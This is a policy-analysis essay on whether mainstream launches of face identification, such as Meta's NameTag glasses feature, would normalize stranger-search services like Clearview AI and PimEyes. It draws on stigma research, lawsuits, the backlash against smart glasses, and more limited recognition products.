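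Clearview's government business has meanwhile continued. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that a federal agency had the service running months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. US immigration enforcement has been another large customer, according to Cushing and Masnick in *clearview*. In *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026), Clearview AI and a child protection group announced in October 2026 that an operation on Long Island had located 34 missing children and teenagers.

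Clearview's product is also becoming more powerful. In September 2026, WIRED revealed the company's prototype of InquiryIQ, an AI agent that looks up a matched person's aliases, employers, addresses and social media accounts. Investigators could already do this by hand, but Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that privacy experts worry automation removes the time and effort that used to limit it. The agent could also attach a stranger's address or job to the wrong face, producing a convincing but false profile. Clearview says that it has not released the tool to police, that a human would have to verify the findings, and that the tool could leave a clearer record of how investigators found information.

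Despite considerable legal pressure, Clearview still collects faces, sells to governments and develops new tools. The one large practical effect has been the loss of private customers. Clearview doesn't pay its fines, so a mainstream launch can't help it by reducing them. A launch could matter a good deal if it weakened the injunction, or if it discouraged the British courts or Austrian prosecutors from imposing measures Clearview could not ignore.

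### PimEyes and other public services

PimEyes began in Poland and later moved its registration outside the EU. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against it in 2021 and announced in December 2022 that it was seeking a fine. The service stayed open, and in 2026 PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* still offered searches to "everyone" and carried a badge reading "GDPR Compliant".

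American law is similarly hard to enforce against PimEyes. Someone in Illinois could sue PimEyes under the same act that hurt Clearview, but they would have to serve papers on a company registered abroad and then find assets to collect from. Clearview has its headquarters in New York, which is one reason the ACLU could get an injunction that Clearview obeys.

PimEyes also competes for customers with sites such as FaceCheck.ID, whose *Reverse Image Search* sells credits for searches of social media, news sites and mugshots under the slogan "Who's This Guy? Let's FaceCheck Him!" FaceCheck.ID presents itself as protection against romance scammers and violent criminals, and displays the names of news organizations that have mentioned it. PimEyes presents itself as a way for people to find their own photos and protect their privacy. Both companies evidently think customers want reassurance before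 they look up a face, which suggests that the practice still carries some stigma.

### How stigma hurts a business

Unlike a fine, which punishes a company for something it did, stigma attaches to a whole kind of business. An investor who avoids tobacco avoids every cigarette maker, however well it has behaved. Stigma could therefore hurt Clearview and PimEyes even in places where they break no law, and they could benefit if face identification in general became more respectable, even if their own conduct stayed the same.

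The management scholar Jean-Philippe Vergne studied how this works among arms makers in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations* (2012). The study combined qualitative research on the industry with a statistical analysis of public disapproval of arms companies worldwide from 1996 to 2007. Companies that also worked in more respectable industries attracted less disapproval. When a company makes both missiles and airliners, the public also thinks about the airliners, and critics find it harder to treat the whole company as an arms dealer.

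If the same holds for face identification, a large AI developer could add it to an assistant and remain respectable, because most people would still know the company for its chatbot or search engine. This somewhat supports the idea that a launch could succeed. But premise 4 requires the developer's respectability to spread to companies that only identify faces, and Vergne's finding doesn't show this. A firm that makes only missiles may not become more popular when an airliner manufacturer makes them too.

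Some evidence suggests that disapproval spreads between companies in the same business. In a later study of the arms industry, Rodolphe Durand and Vergne found that companies became more likely to sell off weapons operations after the press attacked them or their peers. If face identification works similarly, an admired launch might improve PimEyes's standing, but one that caused a scandal might bring PimEyes more criticism than before.

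Stigma hurts a company mostly through the other organizations it needs. After the *New York Times* exposed Clearview in January 2020, Google, Facebook and Twitter demanded that it stop scraping their sites. *Controversial AI software raises privacy concerns*, from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, records that Facebook and other websites questioned whether the scraping broke their terms of service. Apple suspended the developer account Clearview had used to distribute its iPhone app.

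Customers also left. Kenyon, writing for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports that Toronto police officers used Clearview for months before their chief, Mark Saunders, learned of it and ordered them to stop. Customers had to worry about lawsuits as well as embarrassment. The class action named the department store chain Macy's as a defendant because it had used Clearview, and some of the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to pursue Clearview's other customers too.

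Payment firms can do even more damage to a service that sells to the public. In December 2020, after a *New York Times* column about videos of abuse on Pornhub, Mastercard and Visa blocked their cards on the site. Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified users within days. PimEyes also needs payments from ordinary customers, so a card company could harm it more than the German regulator has. Clearview is better protected, because its government customers don't pay by card on a website and often care more about solving cases than about a supplier's reputation.

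The demands of 2020 also show the limits of this pressure. Clearview seems to have lost some customers and perhaps some investors because of stigma, but Google and Facebook never got their users' faces out of its gallery, which kept growing.

### How a respected entrant could help them

Investors would probably react first. The mediator in the class action against Clearview recalled that the size of the class's stake had been hard to settle because too large a share might scare off future investors, "which Clearview needed to survive and to thrive". A company that needs investors this much would benefit from anything that made its business look normal. If Google or Meta launched a face search for strangers, investors might conclude that demand was large and the legal risk bearable. They might also hope that a competitor of whichever company launched it would buy Clearview or PimEyes to catch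 up.

Under the proposed class settlement, the people who sued Clearview would have been paid more if the company became more valuable, which would have given them a small financial interest in its acceptance. Objectors complained that this tied victims' compensation to "the continuation and expansion" of the conduct they had sued over. The sums per person would have been tiny, so the settlement would have been unlikely to change anyone's opinion of face search, but it shows that American courts can punish a company while still letting it grow.

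Platforms might also become less hostile. In 2020 Google and Facebook could object to Clearview as companies that had declined to build the same thing. If one of them sold face identification itself, its objection to scraping would look more like an attempt to keep valuable data from a competitor. It could still enforce its terms of service, and would have a stronger commercial motive to, but the public would have little reason to treat its complaint as evidence that naming strangers is wrong.

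Former private customers could not simply return to Clearview, because the injunction would still bind it. A shop owner who no longer had qualms about face search would have to find another supplier. However, the injunction allows private access that complies with the Illinois act. If users and businesses persuaded Illinois to relax the act, the injunction would presumably allow more private access, even without the ACLU's agreement. So for Clearview's private business, premise 4 depends heavily on premise 3.

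A large developer could also win legal arguments that the smaller companies can't afford to make well. If it persuaded a European court that people who post photos online have also made their faceprints public, PimEyes could cite the ruling without having paid for the case. In the United States, such a precedent would help most where the law is vague. People outside the four favoured states based their claims against Clearview on unjust enrichment, the principle that nobody should profit unfairly at another's expense. Hamilton considered those claims speculative even though Clearview's lawyers had no mainstream product to point to.

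Cases against large companies have so far done Clearview more harm than good. Facebook's $650 million photo-tagging settlement came shortly before lawyers filed the combined complaint against Clearview, and Hamilton saw it as a strong sign that the Illinois act could bring residents substantial relief in that case too. The district court also compared Clearview's proposed settlement with the sums that Google ($100 million), TikTok ($92 million) and Snap ($35 million) had paid. If a developer launched a face search and lost in court, the people suing Clearview and PimEyes would have another such case to cite.

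Regulators might shift their attention from Clearview and PimEyes to the company behind the mainstream launch. They have limited staff, and a face search used by hundreds of millions of people would be a more urgent problem than PimEyes. Enforcement would also be more effective, since a company with offices and revenue in Europe has to take a fine seriously. Officials whose letters to Clearview have gone unanswered for years might prefer to pursue a company that responds.

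In the EU this diversion would be smaller than it sounds. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads most cross-border cases against it. For Google, Meta and OpenAI that country is Ireland, whose regulator has not fined Clearview. The French, Italian and Greek authorities could each act against Clearview because it has no office in the EU, and they would not have to drop those cases to deal with a launch by Meta. In Britain the ICO would have to handle both, but after four years in the courts it is unlikely to drop its case against Clearview when it may be about to establish its power to act.

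### How a launch could hurt them instead

A respected company entering the market could also make the smaller services look worse. If Meta's assistant named only people who had agreed to be found, journalists and judges could ask why PimEyes doesn't do the same. PimEyes can argue that a useful face search has to include everyone whose picture is online, but a popular product based on consent would weaken that argument. Legal music services similarly made it harder to defend piracy as the only convenient way to listen.

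Meta has already drawn a contrast of this kind. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, which summarizes a February 2026 *New York Times* report, Meta was considering letting NameTag recognize people the user already knew through a Meta service, or people with public accounts on a service such as Instagram. It reportedly did not plan to let users look up just anyone. In June a spokesperson said the company was "not building a central face database" (Mehrotra and Cameron, 2026, *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*). The second option would make the contrast with PimEyes much less clear than the first, because someone with a public Instagram account has not necessarily agreed to let passers-by identify them.

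A launch could also take customers from the smaller services. Few people would pay PimEyes if an assistant they already used did the same thing for free. PimEyes might then shrink or close even as naming strangers became more acceptable. This would count against premise 4 but would do little to help the people being identified, since total searches would probably have risen.

The effect on PimEyes and Clearview would depend on the product's design. A product that searched the whole web would take PimEyes's customers, but it would also remove the contrast that makes PimEyes look disreputable. A product limited to people who had opted in would keep that contrast, which would hurt the smaller services' standing. But it would leave most strangers unnamed, and users who had got used to asking for names might go to PimEyes for the rest. Whether losing customers or standing matters more probably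 differs between the two companies. PimEyes depends on public customers and has most to fear from a free rival, while Clearview's police customers want a gallery that includes people who would never opt in.

A large company's product can make a small company's product more useful, and this has already happened with smart glasses. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to PimEyes and used them to identify strangers on the Boston subway. Meta had not launched face identification, and it responded by pointing to the light that shows when the glasses are recording. The students' video went viral, so a large audience also learned about PimEyes and what it could do. This was only a demonstration, and there is no public record of how many new customers it brought PimEyes.

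A launch might improve the companies' standing without changing the law that restricts scraping. The British appeal concerns monitoring and the reach of UK law, and neither question depends on how many people use face search. Clearview would also still owe France €25.2 million, even if American investors came to see it as respectable.

### When large companies point to small ones

Small services can also make face identification more acceptable for large companies to offer. When the *New York Times* asked about NameTag in February 2026, Meta said it often heard of interest in such a feature and that "some products already exist in the market". In April, more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta drop the plan. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED, "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product, we do not." Neither statement named the products.

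A large company could justify launching face identification by pointing to PimEyes, and the launch could then make PimEyes more acceptable. If so, each new service would make the next easier to defend. Regulators would then have a reason to act against small services early, beyond the harm those services do themselves, because leaving them alone would give companies with far more users an excuse to launch their own.

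So far the upward effect looks weak. Clearview and PimEyes have operated for years without leading a large developer to launch a face search for strangers. In the April statement, Meta also took credit for not offering what its competitors do. It probably wouldn't defend itself that way unless it thought selling face identification still looked bad.

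## How mainstream entry can provoke resistance and tighter rules

When a large company starts doing something people dislike, they could come to dislike it more, although the normalization argument assumes they will dislike it less. Many people who had never heard of PimEyes would learn about face identification from a launch by Meta or Google, and those who were angry would have a company they could act against. If their anger led to stricter rules that also covered PimEyes and Clearview AI, people might end up better protected than before the launch. *N*, the harm from the normalization effect, would then be negative and would offset some of the harm people did through the product.

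A privacy group with a small staff has to choose its opponents. PimEyes is hard to bring to court, and defeating it would change one website that most people don't use. Meta has offices, shareholders, advertisers and shops that sell its glasses, and it pays when it loses in court. Journalists and politicians also have reason to prefer the larger opponent, because more of their readers and voters know the product.

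This kind of resistance weakens the normalization argument only if it is about naming people, lasts well beyond a launch, and constrains other companies too. The evidence for each condition is uneven.

### NameTag, from memo to deleted code

Meta tried to include face recognition in its first camera glasses in 2021 but gave up because of technical problems and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). A May 2025 memo shows that Reality Labs, the Meta unit that develops the glasses, planned to try again with a feature called NameTag. The memo became public on 13 February 2026 in a *New York Times* report by Kashmir Hill, Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac. According to an excerpt in Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*, Meta had planned to release the feature first at a conference for blind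 people but did not do so in 2025.

The memo proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups Meta expected to attack it "would have their resources focused on other concerns". Timing a launch around such opposition is unusually direct evidence that a large company takes it seriously. The memo also suggests that people at Meta thought the opposition depended on a limited number of busy organizations. If they were right, the resistance could fade for reasons unrelated to public opinion.

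On the day of the report, the American privacy organization EPIC (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission and regulators in nine states, including California, to keep the feature off the market. It warned that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship, support groups and clinics. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the plan a "privacy and surveillance nightmare" (quoted in Straight Arrow News, *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses*).

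On 31 March, 64 organizations, including privacy groups, a large teachers' union and Consumer Reports, sent a joint letter opposing Meta's plan to add facial recognition (Consumer Federation of America's *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta’s Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition* (2026)). They argued that the feature would help stalkers, blackmailers and scammers and create national security risks, and they promised to oppose it despite their other concerns. On 13 April, the ACLU and 75 other organizations sent a second letter telling Meta to cancel the plan (ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding Facial Recognition Feature* (2026)).

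The March letter also went to Congress, enforcement agencies and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban and Oakley and develops the glasses with Meta. Clearview has no comparable partner for campaigners to write to. An eyewear company has a well-known brand to protect and little to gain from a fight about surveillance, so it may be easier to pressure than Meta.

*Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that WIRED found the dormant NameTag code on 4 June in a phone app downloaded onto more than 50 million devices. Constantin reports that the code had been there since January, before the *New York Times* revealed Meta's plan. It could turn faces seen through the glasses into biometric signatures and store unrecognized ones on the phone. Dellinger describes a system for identifying anyone the wearer looked at, while Engadget's *Wired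 found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* describes one that would tell the wearer when it saw a face it had captured before. A security researcher who reviewed the code found that no part of it was running or sending biometric data to Meta.

Meta removed the code the next day and denied that the timing had anything to do with WIRED's report. Its head of communications, Andy Stone, complained that WIRED had waited until its fourth paragraph to say that the feature was not enabled. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the report "absolutely dishonest" but, as Dellinger points out, did not identify an error in it. Another spokesperson, Ryan Daniels, told Engadget that Meta had made no final decision and would carry out any launch "with full transparency", which is hard to reconcile with a memo about launching while critics were busy.

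By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Meta had launched or cancelled NameTag. Opposition probably contributed to the delay, but public anger can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had also failed to release the feature in 2025, when hardly anyone outside the company knew about it. The removal of the code is better evidence that exposure matters, whatever Meta says about the timing, but Meta gave up little by deleting unused code and could easily restore it.

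### The backlash against camera glasses

Opposition to the glasses themselves has gone further than opposition to NameTag. It peaked in Europe in the summer of 2026, especially in Britain, where newspapers wrote about "pervert glasses" and reported that Meta was working on face recognition (Deccan Chronicle's *Europe Eyes Battle Over ‘Pervert’ AI Glasses* (2026)).

Many of the first bans came from the operators of individual buildings. Eunews reports that courts in Philadelphia and New York State banned the glasses, as did British courts, which feared that wearers would record testimony or photograph witnesses. British restaurants, pubs and theatres followed, and some cinema operators considered a ban, partly to prevent film piracy. Schools in Oslo also banned them, according to Gulf News' *‘Pervert glasses’ spark privacy backlash across Europe* (2026). In September, Hamburg's parliament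 called for banning them on the city's public transport and in its swimming pools.

Other opponents have tried to stop sales of the glasses altogether, as Soares (2026) describes in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*. In August HateAid, a German group that campaigns against digital violence, filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. The eyewear chain Hans Anders stopped selling Meta's glasses in its Dutch and Belgian shops in October. In November the Dutch data protection authority examined six models of camera glasses and advised consumers not to buy them for general use for now. A week later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to bar the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expected a ruling by 24 December.

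German consumer organizations also sued Ray-Ban, arguing that it hadn't told buyers that wearing the glasses in public could break privacy law, and began proceedings against Meta over its advertising. Almost all of these actions rely on things that a company like Clearview doesn't have, such as high-street retailers, consumer advertising and an eyewear brand.

Governments and regulators have mostly moved more slowly. In June, privacy regulators from the G7 countries published a compendium of their approaches to smart glasses, a topic CNIL had made a priority while it chaired the group. The compendium collects existing guidance and creates no new rules. By October, however, *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Kimery, 2026) described regulators as moving from warnings to restrictions.

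That month BEUC, which represents European consumer organizations, wrote to two European commissioners and the head of the EDPB. It warned that wearable devices with hidden cameras could "normalise covert surveillance in everyday life" (BEUC's *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*). The fear that covert surveillance would become normal was thus motivating people to resist it. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have also called for a coordinated EU position.

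Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, one of the commissioners, responded at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December (date from Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications)*). She accepted that the devices need safeguards and said that their benefits for medicine and disabled people do not exempt them from EU law. But she was confident in the EU's existing rules, so the Commission was not yet persuaded that it needed new ones, despite five governments' concern.

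Some European rules may even become looser. In October the EU's member states agreed on a position on changing the GDPR that would explicitly recognize legitimate interests as a legal basis for training AI. Soares reports that the position also drops the Commission's proposal to give people an unconditional right to object to such training. This could make it easier for companies to train models on footage from smart glasses. The changes are not law yet and don't concern face identification, but they show that governments alarmed by a product can still relax a rule that restrains its maker.

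### Filming people and naming them

Most of this resistance is about filming. A British petition to ban the sale of the glasses says they let people record others without consent and upload the footage. WeMove Europe's *Don’t let smart glasses secretly record us* (2026) describes a woman named Toluwa who didn't know a stranger had filmed their conversation until friends sent her the video, which had more than 200,000 views. The courts that banned the glasses wanted to protect witnesses from being recorded, and the cinemas were also worried about people recording their films.

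The G7 compendium similarly gives much more space to whether bystanders can notice a recording light than to face recognition. Some regulators doubt that bystanders can, because nobody has tested the lights thoroughly in the field. On face recognition, the compendium notes that several countries require explicit consent for biometric data, and it summarizes Japanese guidance on cameras that identify faces in shops and advertising displays.

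According to the paper, Japanese courts tend to reject complaints about fixed security cameras unless someone installed them to follow a particular person. Glasses that combine face recognition with location data could track someone from place to place, so that person might have a better claim.

The American letters object directly to identification. The five European governments list face recognition among their concerns, and the EDPB calls its use with smart glasses a high risk to people's rights in public spaces. Opposition to naming strangers therefore comes mainly from organizations and officials, while the popular campaigns are about being filmed. This fits the French survey, in which respondents picked secret photography as a leading worry more than twice as often as the identification of passers-by.

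Measures against secret filming may do little to prevent face identification. A brighter recording light would warn a woman that a man's glasses are filming her, but not that they are showing him her name. A ban on saving footage without consent might not cover a lookup that uses a single frame and then deletes it. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, suggests prohibiting accessories that cover the light without triggering Meta's tamper detection. That would help against secret filming but would not restrict face identification.

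None of these measures would affect PimEyes, which accepts a photo from any phone. The outcry over camera glasses is therefore weak evidence that launching face identification would lead to tighter rules for face search services. A venue ban on the glasses comes closest to preventing both filming and identification, but people inside still have their phones.

Filming is also easier to campaign against than a secret lookup. Toluwa had a video, a view count and a story anyone could understand, none of which a secret lookup would have given her. Even filming often goes unnoticed. In a HateAid study that Soares cites, 61% of adults did not correctly recognize the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

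Still, hostility to filming could make face identification harder to launch. Someone who already thinks of smart glasses as "pervert glasses" probably won't want them to tell the wearer her name too. This would be a bigger problem for Meta than for a company that put face identification in a phone assistant, because people are used to phones.

### What happened to Google Glass

Google began delivering Glass to selected buyers in 2013 for $1,500. A Seattle bar had already announced a ban, and people soon called inconsiderate wearers "glassholes". That June, privacy regulators from Canada, Australia, Mexico and other countries wrote to Google and asked, among other things, how it would handle face recognition in the future. Google had recently barred face recognition apps from the device. When a startup tried to offer one anyway in early 2014, coincidentally also called NameTag, Senator Al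 Franken urged it to delay the launch.

Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015. Privacy was part of the reason people rejected it. ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) cites a survey in which 7 out of 10 consumers said privacy concerns would keep them from using Glass. But Glass also cost $1,500, looked odd and didn't do much that a phone couldn't, so many of the people who cited privacy would probably not have bought it anyway.

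Camera glasses soon returned to the market despite the hostility. The G7 compendium describes a steady progression from the publicized prototypes of the 2010s to cheaper models that manufacturers deliberately make indistinguishable from ordinary glasses. The industry responded to the attention Glass attracted partly by making later models harder to notice, which makes the privacy problem worse.

Opposition to face identification on glasses has had a more lasting effect. More than 13 years after Google banned face recognition apps, Meta's glasses still come without the feature. Technical difficulty explains some of the delay but hardly all of it, since two students built a working version in 2024. Resistance that fails to stop a device can apparently still keep its most disliked use out of the official product for a long time.

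### What photo tagging cost Facebook

Facebook's photo tagging is the best test of what happens after a launch, because the company kept the feature for more than ten years. Facebook began suggesting names for faces in users' photos in late 2010. European regulators objected early, and in 2012, after a review by the Irish data protection authority, Facebook switched the feature off in Europe and deleted the face templates. It brought face recognition back in 2018 for European users who opted in.

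In the United States, the resistance came mainly through the courts. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 under the state's biometric privacy act. A federal appeals court let their class action proceed in 2019, and Facebook agreed in January 2020 to pay $550 million. After the judge questioned whether this was enough, the company raised the sum to $650 million. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, but Texas sued three months later over its past use. In July 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years.

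Texas passed its biometric law in 2009. It requires consent, as the Illinois act does, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Texas brought its first case under the law almost 13 years later, against Meta, a company large enough to be a worthwhile target. It sued Google under the same law later in 2022, and in 2025 Google agreed to pay nearly $1.4 billion to settle that case and other privacy claims.

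Meta's two settlements over photo tagging are the strongest evidence that mainstream entry can increase legal pressure. They total just over $2 billion, many times the European fines that Clearview has left unpaid. Meta paid this even though photo tagging mostly helped people label their friends, which is milder than naming strangers. The Illinois settlement also made the claims against Clearview look stronger.

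But both states had passed their laws before Facebook launched photo tagging, so the feature led them to enforce existing rules rather than write new ones. When biometric lawsuits later became expensive for ordinary employers, Illinois reduced the damages. Launching face identification would probably lead to similar enforcement where the law already forbids it, and much less where it doesn't. It is harder to judge from this case whether new laws would follow.

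The penalties also came years after the launch, and Meta could easily afford them. The Texas settlement, spread over five years, was less than 1% of Meta's revenue for 2024. Engadget reports that the company brought face recognition back to Facebook and Instagram that same year to detect scam ads that used people's faces. Meta may have promised not to build a central face database for NameTag because of the penalties over its earlier one. If so, the lawsuits influenced how Meta designed face recognition more than whether it pursued it.

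### The privacy panic cycle

In 2015, Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, described a recurring "privacy panic cycle". ITIF would therefore expect the alarm over smart glasses to pass. Henwood (2015), in *Panic in Privacy City*, compares this cycle to the "hype cycle", in which enthusiasm for a new technology soars, collapses and recovers.

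In the panic cycle, few people besides experts know much about a technology at first. Privacy advocates then make exaggerated claims about it, the news media carry them to the public and policymakers, and fear builds to what Castro (2015), in *The Sky is Not Falling*, calls the "height of hysteria". As people come to know and like the product, their fears fade and everyone moves on. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) says this has happened many times, from the portable Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones. Castro's other examples include the transistor and RFID tags, the small radio chips that shops use to track goods.

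Ambrose, also at ITIF, applied the cycle to smart glasses in October 2026. Phone cameras once faced similar criticism, she writes, and so did police body cameras, which the public now largely accepts. Anyone who wants to film strangers can already livestream from a phone with no warning light. She concludes that existing recording laws can deal with most misuse and that rules specifically for smart glasses would be premature.

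Even someone who dislikes ITIF's talk of hysteria has good reason to give people's later views of a technology at least as much weight as their first reactions. People who hear about an unfamiliar technology have to imagine how others will use it, and the worst uses are the easiest to imagine. After five years of living with it, they know how their neighbours actually use it, so if they object less by then, they may simply be better informed. ITIF also complains that needless fear delays useful things such as smart meters and electronic identity cards, and blind people who want help recognizing faces could make the same complaint.

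Like premise 2 of the normalization argument, though, the panic cycle predicts that people will stop objecting once they get used to a technology. Hartzog and his colleagues expect this too, but they think it would leave people worse off, whereas ITIF thinks it would correct a mistake. That disagreement is about premise 5, which concerns whether the change would be bad. Anyone who accepts the panic cycle should still expect a launch to make naming strangers seem normal.

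A defender of a launch can try to combine the cycle with backlash by arguing that society would end up with about the right amount of protection whether or not resistance lasted. If face identification turned out to hurt people, they would keep resisting and the law would tighten. If the resistance faded, that would show that the harm had been small.

The argument that mainstream entry provokes resistance works for technologies whose harms people can see. If a new kind of scooter injures many pedestrians, they will keep complaining even after scooters become familiar. But people mostly don't notice when someone looks up their face, so public concern could fade while the harm continued. The argument would be much stronger for a product that told people when someone had identified them.

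Cameras also met resistance and new rules as they spread, which complicates the claim that people simply moved on. In "The Right to Privacy", published two years after the first Kodak, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about "instantaneous photographs". The paper became the basis of much American privacy law. In 1903, after a court refused to help a young woman whose portrait had appeared in flour advertisements without her consent, New York made such uses illegal. A century later, phone makers in Japan added shutter sounds that users couldn't switch off, and the US Congress made it a crime to secretly photograph people's private parts on federal property.

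People may have stopped worrying about cameras partly because rules like these dealt with the worst uses. The alarm could therefore have faded because the fear was groundless, because regulation worked, or because people resigned themselves to cameras. ITIF's evidence doesn't separate these explanations well. For RFID, Castro counted articles about privacy in two-year periods from 2000 to 2015, but newspapers also stop covering problems that persist. Slaw's *Privacy Panic Cycle*, a response on a Canadian legal site, accepts that panics are common but says we can't dismiss them all as baseless. It recommends comparing the risks of each new technology with those of existing ones, which for face identification leads back to the marginal risk argument.

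### Years after a launch

The campaign against NameTag can't show which of these outcomes a launch would bring, because it opposed a feature that nobody had. No customer would have lost anything if Meta had cancelled it. After a launch, legislators would also hear from people who relied on the feature. Meta would already have suffered the bad publicity, so the threat of an outcry would be less useful to campaigners.

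News coverage would probably decline as well, from long reports in the first week of lookups to almost none by the third year. But time could also help opponents. In 2026 they could only describe what a stalker might do with NameTag, while after a launch they might have an actual stalker to point to, a victim willing to speak, and a court case with internal company documents. Facebook agreed to its largest photo-tagging settlement nearly 14 years after introducing the feature and more than two years after shutting it down.

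Sales of smart glasses offer a little evidence about how disapproval affects adoption. *Filmed by Meta's glasses without their knowledge* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) puts sales of Meta's glasses at 7 million pairs in 2025. Most of the bans and lawsuits came later, so this figure can't show that buyers ignored them. In September 2026, at the height of the bad press, AFP still described AI glasses as increasingly popular worldwide, which suggests that the backlash had not eliminated demand. Full sales figures for 2026 would be a much better test.

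Seven million is also less than 1% of the combined population of the United States and the EU. A product can sell very well and still face widespread hostility, because nearly everyone who encounters it may be a bystander. These buyers chose glasses that play music, take pictures and answer questions. Their purchases are not evidence of whether they would want to identify strangers or how those strangers would feel.

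The outcry over Glass came when very few people had a pair, but opposition to Meta's glasses peaked in 2026, after they had been on sale for years and millions of people owned them. Familiarity had not made people more tolerant by then. As more people wore the glasses, more women were secretly filmed, and more people knew one of them. ITIF could reply that panic always rises as a technology spreads and will decline later. That reply is hard to refute in any given year because the cycle has no timetable. The Amsterdam case will be an early test of whether resistance can still restrict a product after millions of people have bought it, though the case is mainly about filming.

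## Useful and limited forms of face identification, and the step to strangers

Many people happily let their phones sort photos by who is in them but would hate a passer-by to use an app to learn their name. Both are face identification, because the software compares an unknown face with many known ones. A developer could launch a limited form that never names strangers. The normalization argument would then apply only if people's acceptance, or the product itself, later extended to identifying strangers. Years of Face ID seem to have done little to make people accept strangers looking them up, so the argument depends largely on whether the product would expand that way.

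### Whose faces a product can name

One of the narrowest designs is PeopleLens, a research headset that Microsoft developed with blind children. According to Microsoft, when the wearer looks towards someone, the headset plays a bump sound and then the person's name, but only if the person has registered and is within four metres. For anyone else, it plays a click. Woodblock sounds help the wearer turn to face a person the system hasn't identified yet. Microsoft's *Using AI, people who are blind are able to find familiar faces* describes a blind boy, Theo, using an earlier prototype to find his mother and his coding teacher in a room. That prototype had a strip of lights that turned green to show people it had identified them.

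Google's and Apple's photo apps group the faces in a user's own pictures and let the user label each group. The user supplies the names, so the app reveals nothing new about who the people are. The people pictured seldom agreed to the analysis, though, and most never learn of it.

Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, went further when it launched Familiar Faces in the United States in December 2025. An owner can label up to 50 regular visitors and get an alert identifying which of them is at the door. The feature is off by default, and Ring says it deletes unlabelled faces after 30 days. But the camera has to scan every face to find the familiar ones, including the faces of couriers who don't know about the feature.

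MacRumors lists two options for Meta's NameTag. One would identify only people the wearer already knows through a Meta service, and the other would also identify strangers with public accounts.

Neither version would let wearers look up everyone, but in a city full of young adults, the public-account version would work much like PimEyes. Instagram has about three billion users, and adults' accounts are public by default. Even the contacts version could identify near-strangers, such as a woman who once accepted a man's follow request and forgot about him.

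Companies have been more willing to identify famous people. A 2023 article in the Deccan Herald notes that Google already had a tool for recognizing celebrities, who could opt out, and that OpenAI was considering the same approach.

| Product | People it can name | Who agrees | Can the subject notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeopleLens | People registered in the system | Registered subjects | An earlier prototype had a light |
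| Google's and Apple's photo apps | People the user has labelled | The user | No |
| Ring's Familiar Faces | Up to 50 visitors the owner has labelled | The owner | Only by spotting the camera |
| NameTag, contacts version | People the wearer knows through a Meta service | Not announced | Not announced |
| Celebrity recognition | Public figures | Nobody, though some can opt out | No |
| NameTag, public-account version | Holders of public accounts | Not announced | Not announced |
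| PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID | Anyone with a photo on the public web | Nobody | No |

The concern about normalization mostly doesn't apply to products that name only people the user knows. If a man's glasses remind him that the woman greeting him is his cousin's wife, he has learned nothing that she would want to keep from him. She may still object to his glasses measuring her face, but her objection would be about biometric data rather than anonymity.

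### What blind and face-blind people ask for

Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, got early access to GPT-4's image features in 2023 through Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. He used them to tell the shampoo from the conditioner in a hotel bathroom. The app later stopped telling him anything about people's faces because OpenAI was worried about privacy. The Deccan Herald reported that Mosen felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

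Mosen had lost descriptions, which don't require identifying anyone, though ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* presented this as a limit on facial recognition. An assistant can tell a user that a woman in a photo has grey hair and is smiling without comparing her with anybody. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) said the company wanted blind people to be able to check their own appearance and enjoy family photos. It stressed that the company was not talking about identification, which it said raised "very complicated legal issues".

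Blind people also want to know who is near them. In July 2026 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that their most common request to the company was "who's in the room with me?" He said they meant people they knew and were not asking for a central database of faces. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, reports that Bosworth had heard much the same from a group for veterans with brain injuries, who often struggle to remember who they are talking to and how they know that person. Bosworth has a product to promote, but the demand he describes is for a small gallery of familiar people and is weak support for building a large one.

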